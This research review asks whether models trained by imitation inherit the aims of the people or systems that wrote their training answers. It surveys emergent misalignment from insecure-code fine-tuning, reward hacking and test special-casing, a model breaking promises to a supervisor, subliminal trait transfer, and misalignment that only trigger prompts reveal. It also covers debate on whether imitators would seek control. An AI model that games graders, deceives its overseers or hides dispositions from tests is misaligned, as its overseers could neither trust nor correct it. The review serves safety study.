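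The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for a prompt, and the user chooses one to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues note that the public dataset JourneyDB contains only pictures that users enlarged, so a model trained on it learns from the users' selections. A company's training data can also include text generated by another company's model. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that the web data used to train their base model could have included outputs from OpenAI's or other companies' models, though not by design.

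The new arrow passes traits on, but only selection amplifies them. If users republished answers at random, the successor to a model that flatters 20 percent of the time would also flatter about 20 percent of the time. If they share flattering answers twice as often as plain ones, they select answers as the grader did in the example, and the same arithmetic applies even though no developer has defined a score. Human text slows the amplification but doesn't cancel it, as in the last column of the table. Ferbach and colleagues prove that when every round includes data from the original distribution, the model stays within a bounded distance of its best fit to that data, and the reward, measured on an exponential scale, still ends up higher than it began.

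Their proof assumes that users' tastes stay the same. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* and let preferences drift toward whatever the model produces. If the model trains only on outputs that users select, an answer with a large enough initial advantage eventually crowds out all the others, and users come to prefer it even if they didn't like it best at first. Which answer wins can therefore depend on where the process started. If enough fixed reference data is mixed in, the model and its users settle into the same state from any starting point.

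## If demonstrators pursue goals, does the copy pursue them too?

Filtering answers by their results can give a training process an incentive that plain imitation lacks, but even unfiltered answers in an SFT dataset come from demonstrators with goals, such as closing a support ticket or making a sale. According to the inheritance argument, a model that copies these answers also copies the choices behind them, although nothing in its loss refers to tickets or sales.

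A common model of imperfect choice makes the argument exact. Suppose answer y brings its writer a payoff V(y), and the writer picks each answer with a probability proportional to exp[V(y)/τ]. When τ is small, the writer almost always picks the best-paying answer. When τ is large, the payoff hardly matters. For any two answers a and b, the writer's probabilities q then satisfy

log [q(a) / q(b)] = [V(a) − V(b)] / τ

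The log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal q, so the same equation holds for the model. If the payoff for a is 2 units higher than for b and τ is 1, both the writer and the model produce a about 7.4 times as often as b. The model's answers fit both an active pursuit of the payoff and a fixed habit, and the two can be told apart only when the payoff changes.

### The changed-payoff test

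*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as, roughly, a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

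The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the opposite way from where it meant to go with probability 0.25. Going right therefore gets the cheese 70 percent of the time, and going left gets it 30 percent of the time. If the cheese is instead on the left with probability 0.9, a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. A program trained to copy the mouse's earlier moves would keep going right and get the cheese 30 percent of the time.

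The test is fair only if the mouse can find out about the change. If someone moves the cheese once, without warning, even a mouse that cares only about cheese goes the wrong way. Kenton and colleagues therefore distinguish between changes an agent can take into account when it settles on a policy and changes that come afterwards.

The same test works for a writer of demonstrations. Suppose a company pays a writer $10 for each accepted answer, and its reviewers favor long answers, accepting 80 percent of them and 50 percent of short ones. The writer makes 90 percent of the answers long and earns an average of $7.70 per answer. Then the company tells the reviewers to favor short answers, and the two acceptance rates switch. The writer hears about the change and makes 90 percent of the answers short. The table compares the writer with several models, assuming that a copy matches its training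 data perfectly and that RL finds the policy with the highest acceptance rate.

| System | Long answers under the old rule | Long answers under the new rule | Accepted under the new rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer | 90% | 10% | 77% |
| Copy trained on the old answers | 90% | 90% | 53% |
| The same copy, retrained on the old answers | 90% | 90% | 53% |
| The same copy, retrained on the writer's new answers | 90% | 10% | 77% |
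| Model trained by RL on the reviewers' decisions, then retrained | 100% | 0% | 80% |

The copy has learned the writer's tendency to write long answers. That tendency changes only if the writer changes and someone collects the new answers. The RL model can adapt through retraining without new demonstrations, because the reviewers' decisions are part of its objective.

Retraining matters because a trained model's parameters usually stay fixed in use. A thermostat can't adapt either. If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat as an agent only when it is taken together with the process that created it. They likewise count the RL training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy. For SFT, the process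 that created the model includes the demonstrators, and in the writer's case they are the only part of it that responds to the reviewers.

Kenton and colleagues also use the test to correct an earlier incentive analysis of a recommender system that maximizes the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks. According to the causal influence diagram, the system has no incentive to change the user's opinions. But if developers fitted the user model to past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions and so the system's choices. The system would then be adapting to its influence on people. They conclude that the graphical analysis is reliable only if the parts of the diagram that aren't decisions work independently of everything else. In SFT, that means the demonstrators' way of answering can't depend on how people react to the model.

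### When the prompt states the rule

The copy in the table can't adapt by itself because it never sees the rule. Suppose instead that half the prompts include a note that reviewers want detail, the other half a note that they want brevity, and the writer follows the note 90 percent of the time. Using the note lowers the model's expected loss on the choice between detail and brevity from 0.69 to 0.33, so SFT trains the model to respond to it, much as it trains a model to tell phone sellers from testers. If someone changes the note, the copy changes its answers as the writer would, so it behaves as if it had the writer's incentive.

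A network could do this by learning a separate habit for each note, or by learning to work out from the note what reviewers reward and supplying it. Both networks would have the same loss on the training data, but a new note saying that reviewers want tables would tell them apart, because only the second would start writing tables. With thousands of different notes in the training data, a general procedure would probably be easier to learn than thousands of separate habits, so more varied demonstrations could produce a copy that passes a wider range of tests.

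Such a copy still responds to the note, not the rule. If the company changes the rule but forgets to update the note, the writer will notice the rejected answers and adjust, while the copy will keep following the note. If someone adds a false note, a writer who knows the real rule can ignore it, but the copy will probably follow it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested real language models for reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards. They changed those beliefs by fine-tuning two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the preferences were reversed. They put the preferences in training documents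 rather than in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve the prompt, or might recognize a test and do what it thought the evaluators wanted.

In one evaluation, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The researchers tested checkpoints from the RL training of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents described the grader as rewarding completion, and 9 percent of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40 and 24 percent. The model's behavior therefore depended much more on the grader late in RL.

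SFT can produce a similar dependence. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, describes three versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The team used SFT to make each version sycophantic toward one authority: users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. They then gave the models new beliefs about which style of Python code each authority preferred. On short programming tasks, every version followed the preference of the authority it had learned to please. Imitation had taught these models to act on an authority's preferences, including ones they learned about later. But gpt-oss-120b had already been through RL, and the unmodified model also shifted toward the grader's preference, by 33 percentage points on average, so the result doesn't show that SFT would have the same effect on a base model.

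### Demonstrators with different aims

An SFT dataset usually has many demonstrators with different aims. If they all answer every kind of prompt equally often, the copy reproduces the average of their answer distributions, as in the example about the Great Wall. This averages their choices, not their aims. Suppose 60 percent of the writers are paid per accepted answer and always write long answers, while 40 percent are paid by the hour and always write short ones. The copy writes long answers 60 percent of the time and short answers the rest of the time, a mixture that no single writer produces.

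*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves that such a copy can't outperform its best demonstrator. Because the copy averages the demonstrators' distributions, its score on any measure of success is the average of theirs. The result changes if the developer lowers the sampling temperature, which makes likely outputs even more likely. Sampling at a very low temperature is like taking a vote among the demonstrators. The copy in the example would write long answers 69 percent of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and always at a temperature near zero.

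Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict the text of human games from the website Lichess, using only games by players rated below a ceiling. They gave the models neither the rules nor a reward for winning. At a temperature of 0.001, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Weaker players often see the good move and blunder in different ways, so almost always choosing the most likely move, as the models do at this temperature, removes many of the players' mistakes. For the model with the 1000 ceiling, the low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, and by more than 5 points in some positions.

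A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than its players. In common positions, the moves in its dataset varied less than in the other two. The researchers suspect that this explains the result, because the players' errors had less chance of canceling out.

The two successful models play better than anyone they copied, but they would fail the changed-payoff test. If the players agreed that the loser of each game would get the prize, they would start giving their pieces away. The models receive only the text of the game so far, so they would have no information about the new agreement and would keep making the moves that used to win. Skill at reaching a goal, even skill beyond the demonstrators', is therefore weak evidence that a copy has an incentive to reach it.

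Voting also can't remove an error that most demonstrators make, and a shared incentive produces that kind of error. If one company pays all its writers per accepted answer and its reviewers prefer long answers, most of the writers will pad theirs. A model trained on those answers and sampled at a low temperature will then pad nearly all of its own.

People tend to answer the questions they know or care about, so *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) weights each demonstrator by the probability that a given prompt came from them. Abreu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on simulated experts' paragraphs about fictional entities. In one experiment, each of 100 experts had only a fifth of the facts right, but their errors were independent, and the model answered over 80 percent of questions correctly at temperature zero. When experts share misconceptions,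 the model can still do better than any of them if each expert writes more about the subjects they know. For two experts, the researchers show that outperforming both requires each to be more common, on average, in the contexts where they are the better one.

The same weighting applies to aims. Salespeople get more weight when the prompt resembles a sales page, as do teachers when it resembles an exam. A copy of many people can therefore appear to pursue different goals in different contexts.

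### Would a good imitator seek control?

Many safety researchers worry about AI systems that pursue a goal without limit, because control over people and resources is useful for almost any goal. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that an advanced imitator of humans very probably wouldn't take control. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they had. A system that took control and then let humanity die out would be easy to distinguish from a human, so it would be a very poor imitation.

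Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised a doubt about this kind of reasoning. Human decisions involve planning, so a flexible model that imitates them should learn something close to a planning process, but probably not exactly the right one. A person might plan only a limited number of steps ahead, or want only so much of something, and the model might learn to plan without that limit. Cohen and Hutter restate the worry in terms of simplicity. "Achieve X" is often a simpler concept than "achieve X as a human would", and learning algorithms tend to favor simple explanations. Krueger is far from certain, and allows that mistakes in imitating a human may be relatively harmless.

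Cohen and Hutter reply that human data would rule out an unlimited planner. Even people who agonize for hours over the wording of a paper don't try to take over the world to improve it. In some contexts, all the recorded human actions might be optimal, but the model has to fit the rest of the data too. "Act as a human would, except in contexts A, B and C" is a more complicated explanation than "act as a human would".

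This reply is strong where the data show people passing up an option that an unlimited planner would take, but weaker where people never had the option. When Grilo (2024) shared an earlier version of the paper on a forum, Matthew Barnett objected that nobody has controlled humanity because nobody has been able to, not because nobody has wanted to. Grilo answered that extra wealth and power bring people less and less benefit, so few would seek them on that scale. Barnett expected that many would. Human records can't settle this because they contain no examples of a person with that much power.

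Geoffrey Miller objected in the same discussion that some people want mass death, and that an AI system could imitate them. Grilo thought such people wouldn't train the most powerful models. The demonstrators in a broad training mixture could still include a few of them. They would have little influence on average, and a low sampling temperature would reduce it further, but a prompt that resembled their writing would increase it.

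The dispute depends largely on how good the imitation is, and a low loss is weak evidence about rare behavior. Suppose a model matches its demonstrators except that it gives a total probability of ε to tokens they would never write. Its expected loss per token rises by −log(1 − ε), which is about ε when ε is small. If ε is one in a million, the increase would be too small to notice, but a model that writes a billion tokens a day would still write about a thousand a day that its demonstrators never would.

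Scattered errors like these wouldn't amount to a plan. For Krueger's worry to come true, the errors would have to be systematic, with the model planning without human limits in certain situations. Cohen and Hutter expect training to correct this, because an advanced learning algorithm will probably make a small change to its explanation if the change fits the data better. That correction requires data on which planners with and without human limits would behave differently. Without such data, both fit equally well, and which one the model learns depends on the network and the training method. Timing could also matter, since a network might learn to plan before it learns how people limit their plans.

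In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) study an imitator that can ask the demonstrator for help and does so less often as it learns. They bound the probability of events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. Ordinary SFT lacks this protection because the model can't ask the demonstrator for help in situations the data didn't cover.

Cohen and Hutter also consider the internal planning an imitator must do to predict people who plan. They argue that a component can work out such a plan without carrying it out. A plan to manufacture computers by sending emails has no effect until someone sends the emails. In an agentic model, however, some output tokens are commands that a program executes, so a copied plan can have real effects. Their case for safety then depends on the plan being one a human would make, which would be somewhat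 lazy and limited in ambition.

Bengio and colleagues warn that AI systems with human-like drives could be dangerous if they also have superhuman capabilities. The chess models outperformed their demonstrators, but Zhang and colleagues stress that their method removes errors and that they have no evidence it produces solutions human experts couldn't devise.

Cohen and Hutter limit their claim to imitation and regard RL agents that plan over the long term as a serious extinction risk. Most chat models go through RL after SFT, often with a penalty for moving away from the imitation model. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that such a penalty may not keep an agent close to the behavior of the people the model imitates. Cohen and Hutter's claim about imitation also assumes that the demonstrators are human. If the demonstrator is an AI system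 trained by RL, a perfect copy would reproduce any tendency that system has to seek control, and it would be no reassurance that no human has ever taken over the world.

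## What do fine-tuning experiments show about inherited aims?

Several research teams have tested inheritance directly by fine-tuning models on demonstrations with a chosen trait, then checking the copies for it. The demonstrations were fixed before training, so any aim a copy picked up came without a control incentive. The copies often acquired more than the demonstrated behavior, and how much more depended partly on whether the training prompts gave an innocent reason for that behavior.

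### Insecure code and the apparent motive

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to programming requests in which the code had security holes that the user hadn't asked for and the answers didn't mention. The fine-tuned model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice, none of which was in the training data. This effect, where training on one narrow kind of bad behavior produces bad behavior in many other areas, is called emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the original rates of misaligned answers were 20 percent on eight questions picked afterwards for their interesting results and 6 percent on 48 questions chosen in advance.

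Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset produced broad misalignment in their tests.

The answers are identical in both insecure datasets, so if copying insecure code were enough to damage a model, the class control should have damaged it too. Only the request differs, and it changes the likely motive of whoever wrote the answer. A programmer who slips a security hole into an unsuspecting user's code is careless or malicious, while one who gives a teacher the flawed example they asked for is helping.

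A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose the model initially treats 1 percent of writers as malicious. Malicious writers put a security hole in 90 percent of their answers when nobody asks for one, and other writers do so in 5 percent. One insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by 18, which raises the probability from 1 to 15 percent. A second raises it to 77 percent and a third to 98 percent. If the user asked for the hole, both kinds of writer would supply it equally often, and the probability would stay at 1 percent after any number of examples. A network doesn't have to do this arithmetic, but the log loss is lower for predictions that agree with it. A model that has learned to predict a malicious writer will also give malicious answers about medicine or money.

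A model may acquire an aim that its demonstrator never had. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, produced emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1 by fine-tuning it on answers that expressed unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Answers that expressed popular tastes had no such effect. The researchers suggest that the model treats the unpopular answers as a sign of bad intent, even though they show none. Another explanation is that unusual data weakens the good conduct that earlier training produced. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that behaved better at the start lost more of their good conduct, which fits this explanation, though they caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

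The class request also confined the misalignment to class-related prompts rather than preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the class version seven times. The models gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, as before, but the rate rose to 7.1 percent when the researchers wrapped the same questions in text about preparing class materials. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both conditions, so the wrapping alone wasn't responsible. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3 percent.

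Diluting the bad demonstrations hides the problem in a similar way. A real SFT dataset would probably contain only a minority of such answers, so the team mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20 percent of the training data, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to at most about 2 percent of ordinary questions. The rate was 31 percent when a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) asked for the answer as Python text. Some misalignment still appeared under that prompt when only 5 percent of the data was insecure code. A developer who tests the model only on ordinary questions could therefore miss a disposition it learned from a few demonstrators.

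### How often the effect appears

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models. They trained each open-weight model on 5,400 examples and scored how it completed 240 neutral sentence openings. When an opening was about what the writer would do after a betrayal, a version of DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code described tracking the person down with a gun. The researchers counted only the difference between the two versions, since any fine-tuning can degrade a model's conduct somewhat.

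The effect appeared in GPT-4o. Of the 12 open-weight models, only two showed it on both training runs, and three more showed it on one of the two. The two consistent models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both have more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also reports worse behavior after insecure-code training in four large models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5-397B. But size can't be the whole explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-Coder-32B was one of the two models in which Betley and colleagues saw the strongest effects.

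In the runs that became misaligned, the models had on average learned 93 percent of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint before broader misalignment appeared. Stopping training at that point gives a model that copies the behavior without most of the apparent motive. Stopping early didn't work for models trained on reckless medical advice. All 12 became misaligned early in training. Some of this result comes from overlap between the training data and the sentence openings, which also concern safety and harm.

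Most of these tests grade short written answers. They show that a copy writes like someone with bad aims, but they don't include the changed-payoff test, so they can't show that it would adapt its behavior to achieve those aims.

### Harmless demonstrations of gaming a grader

Insecure code can hurt someone. In "School of Reward Hacks" (2025), Taylor and colleagues asked whether harmless demonstrations have a similar effect. Their demonstrations showed reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task properly. One example is code that returns the expected outputs for the listed tests and fails on everything else.

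*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 became misaligned after fine-tuning, even though researchers had filtered out demonstrations with harmful behavior. Tan and colleagues found the same with that dataset. Fine-tuning on the dataset's control, a set of very similar examples without the gaming, caused no broad misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein note that the effect was weak or absent in two smaller models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B.

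Training on shortcuts that satisfy a grader is closer to the inheritance argument than training on insecure code, because ordinary demonstrators may well want to satisfy a grader. The result suggests that a model imitating such demonstrators can learn more than their shortcuts. It doesn't show that models learn to game graders mainly through imitation. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* describes a later comparison in which reinforcement learning with a language model as grader led to stronger misalignment than SFT on the same number of samples, once a short warm-up had got the learning started.

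### A trait that survived perfect filtering

In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) tested whether deleting every bad answer stops inheritance. They gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that input as a special case. When a system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to do this, it special-cased the input 28 percent of the time.

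The researchers sampled ten solutions per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model and manual checks to remove any remaining cheating, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the system prompt from these examples and fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on them. On new problems from the same source, the model cheated significantly more often than it had before training. When they kept the system prompt in the training data, training on honest solutions reduced cheating.

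The filter checked only the final programs, but the model was also trained on the reasoning that came before them. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the test cases, 32 percent included an intention to pass them, and 20 percent identified the faulty one. In one example, the reasoning included a possible workaround for the faulty test, but the final function was correct.

A model that copied these examples perfectly would never cheat, because none of them contains cheating. The increase must come from the way a network generalizes from a small dataset. Suppose that before training, the model reasons about the tests on 10 percent of problems and cheats on 40 percent of those, but on only 5 percent of the others. It cheats 8.5 percent of the time overall. Training on honest answers reduces the two cheating rates to 30 and 2 percent, but it also makes the model reason about the tests on half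 of all problems. The overall rate rises to 16 percent, even though the model now cheats less often both when it reasons about the tests and when it doesn't.

Among other OpenAI models, the same examples increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with. For every model, though, training without the system prompt led to more cheating than training with it. Readers of the study proposed training on the programs alone. If the reasoning transmits the trait, this should remove most of the increase. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that the test would be valuable, and noted that they had found the effect only in this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it.

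### Traits in unrelated data

In "Subliminal Learning" (2025), Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pick up a trait from training data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues describe and repeat the procedure in "Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact" (2026). A "teacher" model gets a system prompt telling it to love cats, for instance, and continues sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter removes anything except numbers and separators. A "student", which starts as the same model without the cat prompt, trains on 10,000 of these continuations. When asked about its favorite animal, the student in some cases names cats much more often than it did before training.

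The transfer works mainly when teacher and student start from the same model. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The cat prompt shifts the teacher's activations, the internal values a network computes, in a roughly constant direction. This shift makes the teacher more likely to answer "cats", and it also slightly and arbitrarily changes which digits the teacher writes. The student can lower its loss by learning a similar shift, which helps it reproduce the digits but also makes it prefer cats. In another network, the direction associated with cats would affect digits differently, so training on the teacher's numbers wouldn't push the student toward it.

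Several results support this. When Blank and colleagues removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the trait reached the student. In Qwen2.5-7B, adding the shift directly had no effect for four animals, and none of those four transferred. OLMo-3-7B's own shifts made it worse at predicting Qwen's numbers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites work that found the signal in the rare tokens where teachers with different traits would make different predictions. Leaving those tokens out of the loss removed most of the transfer.

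*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested the transfer of preferences for 30 animals, 30 cities and 30 colors. Student models also came to prefer things similar to the teacher's favorite, sometimes more strongly than the favorite itself.

Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original parameters alone and trains a small addition to them. The rank sets the size of the addition. Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9 percent of answers before training. The table gives the rate after training with Qwen's default system prompt on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher.

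| LoRA rank | Tested with the same system prompt | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all of the model's parameters instead. Blank and colleagues also found it only with low-rank training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it remains unclear how far those results depend on low-rank training.

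A favorite animal is a harmless trait, but Schreiber and Goldstein report that Cloud and colleagues also saw misalignment spread from teacher to student. The condition for this spread is that both start from the same model. Developers often meet it, and *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* describes one such case. A developer couldn't detect such a trait by reading the teacher's data and would have to test the student for it.

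### Attributing the trait to an instruction

Azarbal and colleagues increased cheating by deleting an instruction that accounted for the reasoning in their data. Inoculation prompting does the reverse. The developer adds a request for the unwanted trait to each training prompt, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the request after training.

Tan and colleagues tested whether describing a trait in the system prompt during fine-tuning makes a model less likely to show that trait later. They first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math solutions written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model used both Spanish and capitals on other prompts. After fine-tuning with "You always speak in Spanish" in the system prompt, it answered other prompts in English, often still in capitals. For training on insecure code, gaming the grader and unpopular tastes, they used the prompt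 "You are a malicious, evil assistant". This greatly reduced emergent misalignment in all three cases, and the models still learned the narrow behavior. Schreiber and Goldstein report that emergent misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini fell from roughly 20 percent to 3 percent.

Tan and colleagues think the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. If the model gives a token a probability of 1 percent, the loss on it is 4.6, and training pushes hard to make such tokens more likely in every context. If the instruction raises the probability to 60 percent, the loss is 0.5 and the model has much less to learn. The request for class material in Betley and colleagues' control would work the same way. Consistent with this explanation, an instruction had to describe the trait to help. A similar sentence about writing code for users, with no mention of errors, didn't help.

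In another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) applied the method to the demonstrated behavior itself. They trained the base model Qwen-2-7B entirely on programs written only to pass one visible test. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model learned to cheat less and wrote more correct solutions than when the prompts were ordinary. With two of the four instructions tested, it did better than before training. In most settings, the instructions that brought out the bad behavior most strongly before training also tended to prevent it best, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. But wording mattered in ways that are hard to predict. In a test on flattery, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

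Putting the explanation in the prompt also seems to matter. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, and the model came to endorse that view. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to game tests. It ended up more misaligned than models that hadn't seen the documents, whereas an instruction in the training prompt prevented most of the misalignment. Because this experiment used reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning might produce different results.

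An inoculated model still has the trait, and the right prompt can bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favorite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31 percent of the time when asked in the format of those 90 questions. They then inoculated ten models by training them with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without that prompt, seven of them gave the name Hitler at most 1 percent of the time, but with it the rate was nearly 100 percent. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in many cases.

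*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) finds that when a prompt brings back more of the trait, it also puts the model in an internal state closer to the one the training instruction produces. That would explain why an opposite instruction with similar wording can trigger the trait. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) uses an invented word as the instruction to avoid this problem, but related prompts still bring the behavior back.

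The effect of training also depends on which model wrote the answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When Qwen3-32B had written the answers, repeating the instruction later led to misaligned replies on unrelated questions 21.6 percent of the time. When GPT-4.1 had written them, the figure was 11.6 percent, and similar or opposite instructions had no effect. A model already gives its own answers higher probability, so training on them changes it less.

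## What did the people who wrote the answers have reason to do?

In the fine-tuning experiments, researchers chose a trait and built demonstrations around it. In ordinary SFT, traits can come from the working conditions of the people who write the answers. A writer decides how long to research a question, whether to admit not knowing, and when the answer is finished. Pay, instructions and review influence those decisions, and a model trained on the answers copies the results.

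### Who does the work

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe the selection in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked model outputs and wrote answers to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for about 75 percent agreement with their own labels and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. They trained the people they hired, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The 19 contractors who answered a survey generally said they enjoyed the work and thought the pay was fair, though some found the tasks repetitive.

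Data companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor now recruit such writers in much larger numbers. In *Should an AI Hater Take Cash from an AI Firm?*, the science writer Horgan (2026) cites a New York Times report that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. Horgan also quotes a recruiting email in which Mercor offered $40 to $70 an hour to write prompts and reference answers and to grade model output. Mercor asked for no particular credential and didn't promise any work. Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a listing for people to write research questions and answers, describes a three-minute conversation with an AI interviewer followed by a short paid assessment.

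Pay depends heavily on expertise. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Surge AI's work platform, DataAnnotation, advertises starting rates of $20, $40 and $50. A journalist told Nieman Lab that most projects on Scale AI's Outlier platform, where the work was mainly rating answers, paid $17 to $20. Anthropic requires at least $16 an hour for data labelers, according to the report Casilli reproduces in *New Report by AFP*.

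The work is also insecure. In an essay excerpted by Longreads (2026), the screenwriter Ruth Fowler says that four platforms hired and fired her on seven projects between February and April 2026. Mercor replied that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. The Clarkson Law Firm filed class actions for workers against Scale AI in December 2024 and Surge AI in May 2025, alleging that both companies wrongly treat employees as independent contractors. A writer who can lose the work at any moment has a strong reason to please whoever checks their answers.

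### Time pressure and shortcuts

Suppose a company pays $30 for each accepted answer. A researched answer takes an hour and passes review 95 percent of the time. An answer built from a template takes 20 minutes and passes 80 percent of the time. A writer then earns an average of $28.50 an hour from researched answers and $72 an hour from templated ones.

Most of the reported rates are hourly, which should remove this reason to hurry. One DataAnnotation worker, writing for The Work at Home Woman, saw only an occasional project that paid by the task, and usually reported hours on the honor system. But writers have the same reason to hurry if the company enforces a target time. A writer who is paid $50 an hour and needs an hour for a task with a 30-minute target can work the second half hour unpaid, earning $25 an hour, or finish a worse answer on time.

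Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 data workers for a feature in The Verge, and some of them described this choice. Mercor used software that recorded their working time to the second. One worker saw colleagues disappear from a project after they admitted exceeding the time target, and began stopping the clock to finish tasks unpaid. Another, whose target fell from eight hours per task to five and then to three and a half, turned to chatbots for help. Mercor told Dzieza that many complaints came from people who expected a full-time job rather than project work. The interviews show that some writers had a reason to hurry, but not how hurrying affected the text.

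The best measurements of writers' shortcuts come from an older kind of dataset, built for language inference. To build one, researchers showed crowd workers a photo caption and asked for three sentences: one definitely true given the caption, one that might be true and one definitely false. Models then had to learn which was which. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the workers' sentences without the captions. It should have done no better than always choosing the most common label, which is right about a third of the time, but it was right 67 percent of the time on one dataset and 53 percent on another.

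The workers had developed habits that revealed the answer. They often made a sentence false by adding a negation such as "nobody", and made one true by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For a sentence that might be true, they added a purpose or some other detail. These habits fit the idea that paid writers try to save effort, but the study didn't vary pay or time limits, so this explanation is a conjecture. The idea that working quickly also leads writers to use templates in chat answers is even more speculative.

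Models can also learn the habits of individual writers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied three datasets in which a few people had written most of the examples. Models did better when given the writer's identity as an extra input, and they could recognize the most productive writers from the text alone. They often did worse on examples by people who hadn't contributed to the training data, so part of their apparent skill at the task came from learning particular writers' habits.

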